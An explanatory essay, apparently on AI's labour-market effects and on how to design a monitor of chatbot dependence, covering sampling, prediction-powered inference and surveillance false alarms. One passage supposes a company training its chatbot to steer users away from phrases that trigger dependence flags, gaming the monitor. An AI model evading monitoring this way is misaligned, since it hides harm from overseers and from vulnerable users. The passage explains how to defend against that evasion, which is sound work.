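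They then explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for one year it hires and dismisses nobody. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds left, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%. The group aged 26 to 30 also loses its oldest members, but last year's 25-year-olds replace them, so it stays the same size.

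A single lasting cut in hiring can also produce a gap that grows for years. Suppose that everyone enters the occupation at 22, and that hiring falls by 20% in late 2022 and stays at that level. The group aged 22 to 25 then shrinks by 5% of its original size each year, as smaller intakes replace larger ones, until it levels off in late 2026, 20% smaller. The gap would be about 13% by July 2025 and 18% by June 2026, compared with the 15% and 19% that the payroll study found.

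A gap in employment can widen for years while the gap in hiring stays the same. This weakens one of the main arguments for an AI effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think interest rates are an unlikely cause partly because the employment gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The same point removes an apparent conflict with New York Fed researchers, who found that the gap in job adverts stopped growing after 2023, because adverts measure new openings while payrolls measure how many people are employed.

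The calculation has limits. The effect of a single hiring cut should fade sooner than in the example, because many people start these jobs at 23, 24 or 25. Something must also have kept hiring low in exposed jobs after rates began to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find similar gaps among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations hire at more similar ages.

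Job adverts can show whether firms have cut back on hiring junior staff in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that adverts for junior and senior roles in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel. Liberty Street Economics found the same pattern using a different exposure score. It also found that adverts for exposed jobs began to fall behind those for other jobs before 2022, with no clear further change in the trend after ChatGPT's release.

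Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, published by the Dallas Fed, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same database of adverts. They compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. By early 2025, an occupation in which AI could automate an extra 10% of the tasks had about 8% fewer adverts relative to others, and the results for the whole country were similar. Comparing within industries is an improvement because it removes the effect of a slump in all jobs at technology companies. But Dodini and Smith don't discuss whether the gap was already opening before ChatGPT, and the New York results suggest it was, so it's too early to attribute the 8% to AI.

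### Denmark and the whole labour market

Danish researchers can link workers' official records to surveys of how they and their employers use AI, which most American researchers can't do. When the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this, they found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report. Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell in Denmark too, but according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the changes were no different at firms that encouraged AI use than at firms that didn't. A second round of the research, from July 2026, found that nearly everyone used chatbots at workplaces that supported them, still with no measurable effect on earnings, according to Frank and colleagues.

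This is a more direct test than comparing occupations, but AI may also have affected the comparison firms. Their staff might use chatbots without their employer's encouragement, and managers might put off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon.

The Budget Lab at Yale used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. This finding hardly conflicts with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 7.4% of the dashboard's sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. If 11% of those jobs disappeared and none of the workers who lost them found other work, total employment would fall by less than 0.5%.

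Much of the disagreement comes from studying different people and different outcomes:

| Research | People or jobs covered | Outcome | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers at a fixed set of ADP's clients, by age | Employment | A widening gap at ages 22–25 only |
| Frank and colleagues | Benefit claimants of all ages | Unemployment risk | Risk in exposed jobs rose before ChatGPT |
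| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Online adverts | New vacancies | Decline from spring 2022, at junior and senior levels |
| Dodini and Smith | Online adverts, mainly in Texas | New vacancies | Decline in exposed jobs within industries |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and firms | Earnings, hours, employment | No difference linked to AI use |
| Budget Lab at Yale | American households | Total employment | No clear link with exposure |

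Unemployment claims are a poor measure of the effect that the payroll study describes. Graduates who have never had a job often can't claim benefit, so claims may not rise if firms hire fewer of them. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in highly exposed jobs, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. These graduates were also less likely to get well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the whole market for graduates had weakened.

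One of their results suggests that AI had an effect. Before December 2022, graduates whose first jobs were more exposed to AI earned more than others with similar backgrounds. Afterwards, that premium was about 70% smaller. The result is worth taking seriously, although the salaries are estimates from the data company Revelio Labs and the interest rate problem applies here too.

The studies also use a single date to mark the arrival of AI, which Frank and colleagues consider a mistake. AI models had been improving before ChatGPT and have improved faster since, and employers may act on what they expect AI to do. Comparing employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could attribute the effects of higher interest rates to AI, and could miss the effects of much better models released years later. Frank and colleagues' data on claims end in October 2025 and their job histories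 in December 2024, and they acknowledge that their findings are not a forecast.

Most plausibly, a general slump in hiring began in early 2022 and hit young people in office jobs hardest, and AI may have added to it from about 2024. The payroll data are consistent with this but don't establish that AI contributed.

### ADP's clients and its revised figures

When a company switches its payroll to ADP, its staff appear in ADP's records even though nobody has been hired. The payroll study avoids this problem by following only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. But that leaves out start-ups and firms that closed, and surviving firms tend to grow faster. Including firms that joined or left gave similar results. The dashboard's five-year window moves forward every month, so its set of firms keeps changing slightly, which could cause drift.

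ADP's clients also differ from other employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the payroll data but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, with a 95% interval from −5.5% to +1.1%. The two sources give similar gaps for information, finance and professional services, at 23% and 21%. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a gap of −7% and the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25% faster. A change in the survey's population weights explains some of the difference. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about office work at ADP's clients than about young Americans in general.

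ADP faces the same problem in its monthly estimate of US private employment. Richardson and Decker (2026) explain in *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* that firms that outsource their payroll tend to be more resilient and grow faster. ADP corrects for this by weighting its data to match an official count that covers more than 95% of the workforce but arrives about five months late. It adjusted for its clients' faster growth once a year until January 2026, and now does so every quarter. The official count was also missing an unusual number of figures on workplace size, so ADP had to use broader categories and revised its entire historical series to match.

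According to Econbrowser's *Private Employment Growth at a Crawl, Small Firms Gain, Manufacturing Down*, ADP's revision made the job gains of 2025 smaller, turned a gain in manufacturing jobs into a loss, and showed small firms growing faster than large ones instead of the reverse. ADP (2026) now estimates that private employers added 398,000 jobs in 2025, about half as many as in 2024. In Econbrowser's *Nowcasting January Private NFP* (2026), a regression linking monthly changes in ADP's series to changes in the official one fitted less well after the revision, with adjusted R² falling from 0.58 to about 0.50. That doesn't prove the revision made ADP's figures worse, because the official series was about to be revised as well.

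Very recent figures are also revised. On 10 February 2026, ADP estimated that employers had added an average of 6,500 jobs a week in the four weeks to 24 January. A week later, it raised that estimate to 7,750.

None of this altered the 19% gap, because the Stanford researchers don't weight their sample to match the official count. But this also leaves their figures uncorrected for the ways in which ADP's clients differ from other employers. The bias cancels out of the gap if those clients grow faster in exposed and less exposed jobs alike, but not if they have cut junior office jobs more than other employers have. The lab plans to use a larger, reweighted sample in future. Payroll data are still valuable because they are available quickly. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) describes a study in which private data, including ADP's, helped to predict the official monthly job figures.

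### Old profiles, empty adverts and convenient explanations

A LinkedIn profile shows a new job only after its owner adds it. Suppose that 100 graduates from each class find work in the autumn, and 20 of them take a year to update their profiles. An analyst who downloads the data the following spring will see 100 jobs for the previous class and 80 for the latest one, so hiring will appear to have fallen by 20% when it hasn't changed.

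Frank and colleagues had a related problem because their data, which ended in December 2024, covered the newest classes for less time. At first, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. But when the researchers counted only jobs that started within 12 months for every class, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had still found work faster than their classmates.

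The choice of data can even change which explanation the results seem to support. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll records, and the link with AI remained. However, they identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority code in the profile data, so the definition of "junior" may matter as much as the data source.

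A job advert doesn't always mean there is a job to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more adverts that they are less intent on filling. If firms go from one advert per real vacancy to 1.25, vacancies can fall by 20% while the number of adverts stays the same. This might partly explain why the decline in adverts for exposed jobs seemed to stop after 2023. Dodini and Smith note that online adverts also cover farming and construction poorly, and these are among the less exposed jobs that the studies use for comparison.

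Unlike the other records, company announcements can give a reason for job losses, though it may not be the true one. Frank and colleagues note that firms name AI in a growing share of announced job cuts. They also describe the suspicion of "AI washing", where executives blame AI for cuts caused by weak results or by hiring too many people in the pandemic. An executive may well prefer to tell investors that the company is adopting new technology than that it hired too many people in 2021. A rise in layoffs attributed to AI could therefore reflect a change in how companies explain their layoffs.

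Counting layoff announcements can also miss some of AI's effects. A firm that stops recruiting graduates because AI does their work has no layoffs to announce, and the payroll study suggests that most of the change has come through reduced hiring. Even if every company explained its layoffs honestly, the number attributed to AI could seriously underestimate its effect on employment.

### Results that would favour each side

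If hiring dropped only once, in 2022, the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds should stop widening by about the end of 2026. If the gap keeps growing through 2027, something must have reduced hiring again, and AI would be a strong candidate. If it stops growing and then narrows as the effects of high interest rates fade, the argument by Frank, Iscenko and their co-authors will look more convincing.

Earlier changes in interest rates can also serve as placebo dates. If exposed jobs did equally badly in slowdowns before generative AI existed, then AI isn't needed to explain the recent one. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that adverts for exposed jobs fell more than adverts for other jobs in early 2020. However, young people's employment held up better in exposed jobs than in others that year, perhaps because they could work from home, so the pandemic is hard to compare with the recent slowdown.

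The most informative comparison would be between similar firms that do and don't use AI. If AI is reducing junior hiring, that hiring should fall more at the firms that use AI, starting around the time they adopt it. Frank and colleagues cite research comparing American firms that advertise for staff to introduce generative AI with firms that don't. It found that junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the other firms from 2023. This supports an AI effect, but junior employment overall had already begun to flatten in mid-2022, and firms that adopt AI early may also be the ones most determined to cut costs.

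Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make this comparison because ADP hides the identity of its clients. They compared states instead, and found that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19%, in states where people use Claude most, but those states may also have more technology companies. ADP could match its payrolls to firms' spending on AI before it removes the firms' names. Researchers could then see whether a firm's hiring changed before or after it started paying for AI.

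## How should a monitor be built so that its errors show?

Economists can check payroll data against official employment figures, but nobody publishes an official count of people who depend on chatbots. So anyone who builds a monitor of dependence must also build a way to check it. Suppose a UK health agency wants to try. It has some reason to, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that AI users in the UK increasingly turn to AI for emotional advice and company.

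### What to settle before choosing a trace

The agency should begin by defining the harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but did not find that these bonds amount to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Until researchers can show that a disorder exists, the agency can't count cases of it, but it can count people who have shown all three signs of dependence in the past three months: loss of control, distress without a chatbot, and neglect of other things.

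The population could be everyone aged 16 or over in the UK who has used a chatbot in the past month. The agency also needs to specify which decision the monitor will inform. Suppose it will pay for specialist treatment if more than 0.3% of users are dependent. That threshold determines how accurate the monitor has to be. An error of 0.1 percentage points wouldn't matter if the true rate were 1%, but it could reverse the decision if the true rate were 0.25%.

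The agency could start from existing questionnaires for a reference measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, offer 20 questions about loss of control, withdrawal, changes in mood and negative effects. They tested these on Chinese students, so the agency would have to test them again on British adults. It would also have to decide what score counts as dependent. The eight-question scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults whom the researchers classed as dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements on the dependence scale, though less strongly than the others did. Counting only people who agreed would have missed many of them.

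An interview about particular events avoids some of this trouble. A trained interviewer can ask when someone last tried to stop and what happened next. Forum posts can help the agency write the questions. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, searched 3.3 million Reddit posts for people who mentioned both AI and severe distress, and closely read some of their posts to design a survey. They then gave the survey to 202 adults with recent mental health concerns to test whether other people had similar experiences.

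The agency could also add a few questions to the nationally representative survey that DSIT, the UK's technology department, runs each year, which includes a paper version. The survey would cover users of every chatbot. But if about 0.2% of users are dependent, a survey that reached 2,000 users would find only four or five of them. It would be better suited to tracking more common signs, such as having tried to cut down.

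The agency needs a trace only at this point. Suppose a chatbot company with a million British users agrees to run software on its logs to flag users whose conversations suggest dependence.

### How 5,400 interviews can correct a million records

The software flags 4,000 of the million users, or 0.4%. The agency interviews a random 400 of them and finds that 200 are dependent. It also interviews a random 5,000 of the users whom the software did not flag and finds one more. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, because a cheap measure covers everyone and an expensive one covers a random sample from each group. The estimate is

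$$\hat{\pi} = w\,\frac{d_1}{n_1} + (1-w)\,\frac{d_0}{n_0}$$

where $w$ is the share of users flagged, $d_1$ is the number of dependent people among the $n_1$ flagged users interviewed, and $d_0$ is the number among the $n_0$ unflagged users interviewed. Here it is

$$0.004 \times \frac{200}{400} + 0.996 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22%. The single case among the unflagged users stands for about 199 people, so finding one or two more or fewer would noticeably change the result:

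| Dependent people found among 5,000 unflagged users | Estimated number the software missed | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20% |
| One | 199 | 0.22% |
| Three | 598 | 0.26% |

The 95% confidence interval for one case in 5,000 runs from almost zero to about 0.11%. Adding the 0.20% from the flagged users gives a range of 0.20% to 0.31%, even before allowing for chance in the flagged group. The agency's threshold of 0.3% is just inside that range. If the agency interviewed 20,000 unflagged users and found four cases, the range would narrow to about 0.21% to 0.25%, and the agency could more confidently decide against paying for treatment.

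Half of the software's flags are wrong, but they still save a lot of interviews. Without them, the agency would need to interview about 44,000 randomly chosen users to get an estimate as precise as the one from these 5,400. At £50 an interview, that would cost £2.2 million instead of £270,000.

Interviewers make mistakes too, and because cases are so rare, even a few mistakes can distort the estimate. If they wrongly classified one healthy person in 1,000 as dependent, they would record about five false cases among the 5,000 unflagged users. The estimate would rise from 0.22% to 0.32% and cross the threshold. A second interviewer should therefore reassess every unflagged person who seems dependent, without knowing the first interviewer's decision.

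People can also refuse to take part. Suppose that half of the flagged users are dependent, and that only 30% of them accept an interview, compared with 60% of the other flagged users. Then a third of the people interviewed would be dependent, and the flagged users' contribution to the estimate would fall from 0.20% to 0.13%. Paying people for their time would help. The company could also report whether those who refused had used the chatbot more heavily than those who accepted.

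### Prediction-powered inference

A newer version of the same idea works with almost any prediction from a machine-learning system. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by taking the average prediction for everyone and subtracting the average error in a checked sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right)$$

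Here $N$ is the number of unchecked users and $n$ is the number checked. $f$ is the software's prediction from a user's conversations, which are $\tilde{X}_i$ for an unchecked user and $X_i$ for a checked one. $Y_i$ is the interview result (1 for dependent, 0 for not). The second average, which the researchers call the rectifier, measures how much too high the predictions are.

Suppose the agency interviews 5,000 users chosen at random from the whole million. The software flagged 20 of them, of whom 10 are dependent, and missed one other dependent user. It therefore made ten false positives and one false negative, so the rectifier is (10 − 1) ÷ 5,000, or 0.18%. Subtracting that from the software's estimate of 0.40% gives 0.22% again.

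This method also works for predictions on a scale and for quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, for a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics.

Predictions shrink the confidence interval only if they are good enough. In this example the software makes 11 errors and there are 11 dependent people, so the interval would be no narrower than one from the interviews alone. With worse predictions it would be wider. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the predictions a weight, which can fall to zero if they are useless. The best weight here is about one half, which gives 5,400 interviews the precision of about 10,000. The two-phase design gave them the precision of 44,000, because it included far more flagged users than a random sample would.

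*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating predictions as checked labels makes a study look more powerful than it is. Analysts who do this will plan too small a study. If the agency repeated its 5,400 interviews every year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.09 percentage points, such as a rise from 0.22% to 0.31%. It would often miss a smaller rise, even with a million users in the logs.

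The basic method requires the checked users to be a random sample of the same population, and volunteers don't meet that requirement. The agency also can't use the same interviews to train the software and to measure its errors, because the software would appear more accurate on the people it was trained on than on anyone else.

### Twenty-six false alarms a year

An annual estimate is too slow to catch a sudden change, so the agency might also watch weekly indicators, such as searches about chatbot addiction, posts from people trying to quit, and the number of users flagged. Suppose it watches 50 indicators, and each has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm in a week when nothing has happened. The agency would then get 26 false alarms a year on average (50 × 52 × 0.01). If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 39%.

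Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would leave about one false alarm every four years, but the monitor would miss more real harm. If a harm raises an indicator by three standard deviations of its normal weekly variation, the looser threshold detects it in a given week 75% of the time and the stricter one only 24%. The agency could instead keep the looser threshold but wait for two alarms in a row. If weeks were independent, this would produce about as few false alarms as the stricter threshold and detect the harm within two weeks 56% of the time, compared with 42% for the stricter threshold. Because weeks aren't independent, the real advantage would be smaller.

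Public-health agencies mostly accept many false alarms and have people sort through them. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in England that checks more than 12,000 series of figures from family doctors, emergency departments and a telephone helpline every day, and produces about 100 alarms. A series sets off an alarm when it rises above a 99% prediction interval (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2016, *The potential impact of media reporting in syndromic surveillance*), so chance alone would produce roughly 60 to 120 alarms a day across 12,000 series.

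An analyst scores each alarm on how large it is, whether it repeats a recent one, whether it goes against the national trend, and whether several systems show it at once. If the score is high enough, a senior epidemiologist usually looks at the season, the places and ages affected, and how severe the illness is. Of 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015, 62 led to a public-health alert and another 380 to closer monitoring.

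That is about one alert for every 1,100 alarms, which may be acceptable if it means noticing outbreaks early. We can't tell from the record how many outbreaks the system missed. Lake and colleagues also caution that an alert reflects a decision by staff, who may have been wrong. When the researchers trained software to imitate these decisions, their preferred version identified only 32 of the 62 alerts, partly because the epidemiologists knew things that weren't in the database.

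### From 1.8 million reports to 26 new warnings

Drug regulators also sort possible harms in stages. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the figures for a database of suspected side effects:

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that the agency examined in detail | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals that its safety committee assessed | 60 |
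| Signals that led to new product information | 26 |

The stages don't match exactly, because national regulators contributed 27 of the 60 confirmed signals. The agency contributed the other 33, or about one for every 36 it examined. Of the 60, the committee decided that 12 needed only routine monitoring, and it was still assessing 21 at the end of the year.

Reports of side effects don't show how many people took a drug, so regulators need other data to find out whether the drug is responsible. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes one source, the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to later diagnoses for more than nine million health plan members. Researchers use it to check the safety of new vaccines every week. They found that young children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had twice as many seizures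 as children who received the chickenpox vaccine separately (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73 times). Further analysis confirmed this, and the official advice changed.

The same system can also reassure people. When a few people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after receiving a new meningitis vaccine in 2005, the linked records showed no increase in risk. There were too few vaccinated people to rule out an increase, but the evidence was good enough for vaccination to continue while larger studies began.

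A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week on a year's accumulating data, has roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm. The vaccine researchers therefore use a sequential test, which sets a higher threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at a level chosen in advance. Even with such a test, an early signal may not last. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) cites a shingles vaccine that at first seemed to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome fivefold, an increase that later disappeared.

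Vaccines suit this method better than chatbots do. A vaccination has a date, and most side effects appear within a short, predictable period, whereas dependence on a chatbot might take months to develop. The method should therefore work better for a sudden event, such as the withdrawal of a popular model, than for slow changes in how people use one.

### Three sources and one news story

The English analysts score an alarm higher if several systems show it at once, which is usually sensible but can mislead. In August 2015, a water company found traces of a diarrhoea-causing parasite in the water supply of about 300,000 households in north-west England and told them to boil their water. Elliot and colleagues report that visits to family doctors for diarrhoea rose by 28.5% in the affected areas. Out-of-hours visits and helpline calls rose too, while neighbouring areas saw no significant increase.

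Yet local investigators could not link a single laboratory-confirmed case to the water. Elliot and colleagues think the increases were mostly due to news coverage and official advice to see a doctor about symptoms. All three sources depended on people deciding to seek help, so the same publicity could distort all three. Laboratory tests were a better check. The number of tests rose from 155 to 264 a week, but the share that came back positive stayed low during that peak.

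Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence when they fail independently, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that before looking at the data, the agency thinks there is a 5% chance that dependence has risen sharply. Each of three sources has an 80% chance of jumping if dependence has risen sharply and a 20% chance if it hasn't, so one jump multiplies the odds of a sharp rise by four. If the sources fail independently, three jumps multiply the odds by 64, and the chance goes from 5% to 77%. If one news story drives all three jumps, together they multiply the odds by only four, and the chance goes to 17%.

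The agency should therefore write down in advance what could make each source wrong:

| Source | Likely causes of a false rise |
|---|---|
| Searches about chatbot addiction | News coverage, changes to the search engine |
| Posts from people trying to quit | News coverage, changes to the forum |
| Doctors' notes that mention chatbots | News coverage, new questions on admission forms |
| Interviews with a random sample of users | Refusals, interviewers' mistakes |

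If the first three rise together in the week of a famous court case, they should count as one piece of evidence. A rise in the interview results as well would be much more convincing, although a famous case could still make people more willing to describe themselves as dependent.

### Working rules

Before collecting any data, the agency should publish its definition of dependence, its search terms, the version of its software, its thresholds and the planned number of interviews. Otherwise it could choose whichever analysis supports what it already believes. Davis describes how this nearly happened by accident in tests of vaccine safety. An early test required researchers to choose in advance how large a risk to look for. If a vaccine raised the risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase would favour the conclusion that it was harmful, while a test for a doubling would favour the conclusion that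 it was safe. The researchers replaced it with a test that estimates the size of the risk from the data. They also limited the weekly data to a few simple counts, because each extra question adds work and, if it leads to another test, another chance of a false alarm.

Next, the agency should run the monitor without publishing the results, ideally for a year to cover every season. The vaccine researchers first replayed old data to see whether their system would have detected known side effects. The test suggested that an older whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The health plans had become better at recording seizures over time, which made the newer vaccine look worse. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the result reversed.

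The chatbot monitor could be tested on data from August 2025, when many users lost access to GPT-4o, and on placebo dates when nothing happened. Running the monitor for a period without publishing its results also prevents publicity about it from affecting the searches and posts it counts. But the agency should agree beforehand on what evidence of serious harm would make it publish early.

Once a monitor starts publishing, it should keep every figure as it first appeared and show each revision beside it. Late data are normal, and Gandhi and colleagues note that vaccine researchers often wait until records are at least 90% complete, and some studies waited 12 weeks. Readers can judge a new figure better if they know how much earlier ones changed. Revisions also affect the alarms because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains, sequential tests assume that data from earlier tests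 will not change. If posts that set off an alarm in March turn out in May to have come from bots, the record should show both the alarm and the correction.

Finally, the agency should say at the start what would lead it to retire the monitor. People keep using a familiar series after it stops working, and those who run it have reasons to defend it. Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The other eight weeks could split the high ones into at most nine runs, so at least one run lasted 12 weeks or more. A rule to suspend the service after ten high weeks in a row would have stopped it during that period.

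The chatbot agency can't apply such a rule because it has no weekly count, but it could suspend any indicator that moved in the opposite direction to the interview results two years in a row. It could close the whole monitor if the company withdrew access, if fewer than a third of invited users agreed to an interview, or if nobody had used the results for a decision in three years. Choosing these limits before anyone knows which results they will affect matters more than their exact values.

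### Privacy, gaming and cost

Many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and they didn't agree to help a health agency. Stein and colleagues suggest either asking users to donate their data or using methods that preserve privacy. The Vaccine Safety Datalink offers a practical model. Its coordinating centre sends code to each health plan, which runs it behind its own firewall and sends back only the minimum data. The chatbot company could likewise return weekly counts and keep the conversations. Software would still be reading private chats for a new purpose, so users should be able to opt out, and the agency should report how many do.

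Monitoring could also harm the people it is meant to help. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people most often turned to AI because they didn't want to burden others, and that those with more serious conditions were less likely to want a chatbot to escalate a crisis. If users thought that a flag could lead to a call from a doctor or the police, some would stop confiding in anyone. The best protection is to keep counting separate from intervening, so that a flag has no effect on a user's account and the agency never sees it. Everyone chosen for an interview would get the same invitation. If people accepted at similar rates, only about 7% of those invited would be flagged users, so an invitation would reveal little about whether someone had been flagged. Interviewers would still need a plan for helping someone in immediate danger.

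The company has an interest in a low estimate, so it might train its chatbot to steer users away from the phrases that trigger a flag. Suppose this halves the number of flagged users from 4,000 to 2,000, of whom 1,000 are dependent, while the total number of dependent users stays the same. The other 1,199 or so dependent users are now unflagged. Interviewing 5,000 unflagged users would identify about six dependent users instead of one, so the estimate would still be 0.22%.

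This protection works only if the company can't influence who gets interviewed, so an outside body should draw the sample. The monitor also shouldn't rely on the company to report problems. In a European pilot scheme from 2018 to 2025, drug companies could notify regulators of signals they had found in the side-effects database. According to the European Medicines Agency, companies sent 61 notifications and regulators confirmed one. Stein and colleagues write that where governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. The monitoring agency should therefore insist on the right to publish before it agrees to take part.

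A harder objection is that the money would be better spent on surveys and trials. Trials are clearly better for finding out whether chatbots cause dependence, because counting dependent users can't show this. But at a rate of 0.22%, a trial of 1,000 people would include only about two cases. Lai and colleagues also point out that experiments struggle to reproduce the mixture of influences in people's lives.

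Surveys need very large samples to measure a rare harm, and ADP Research notes that falling response rates have made official American statistics less precise. The monitor's interviews are also a survey, but the chat logs make them about eight times more efficient by showing where to look. The weekly indicators are harder to defend, because they need constant attention and nobody has shown that they would detect dependence early. If the agency can fund only the interviews or the indicators, it should choose the interviews.
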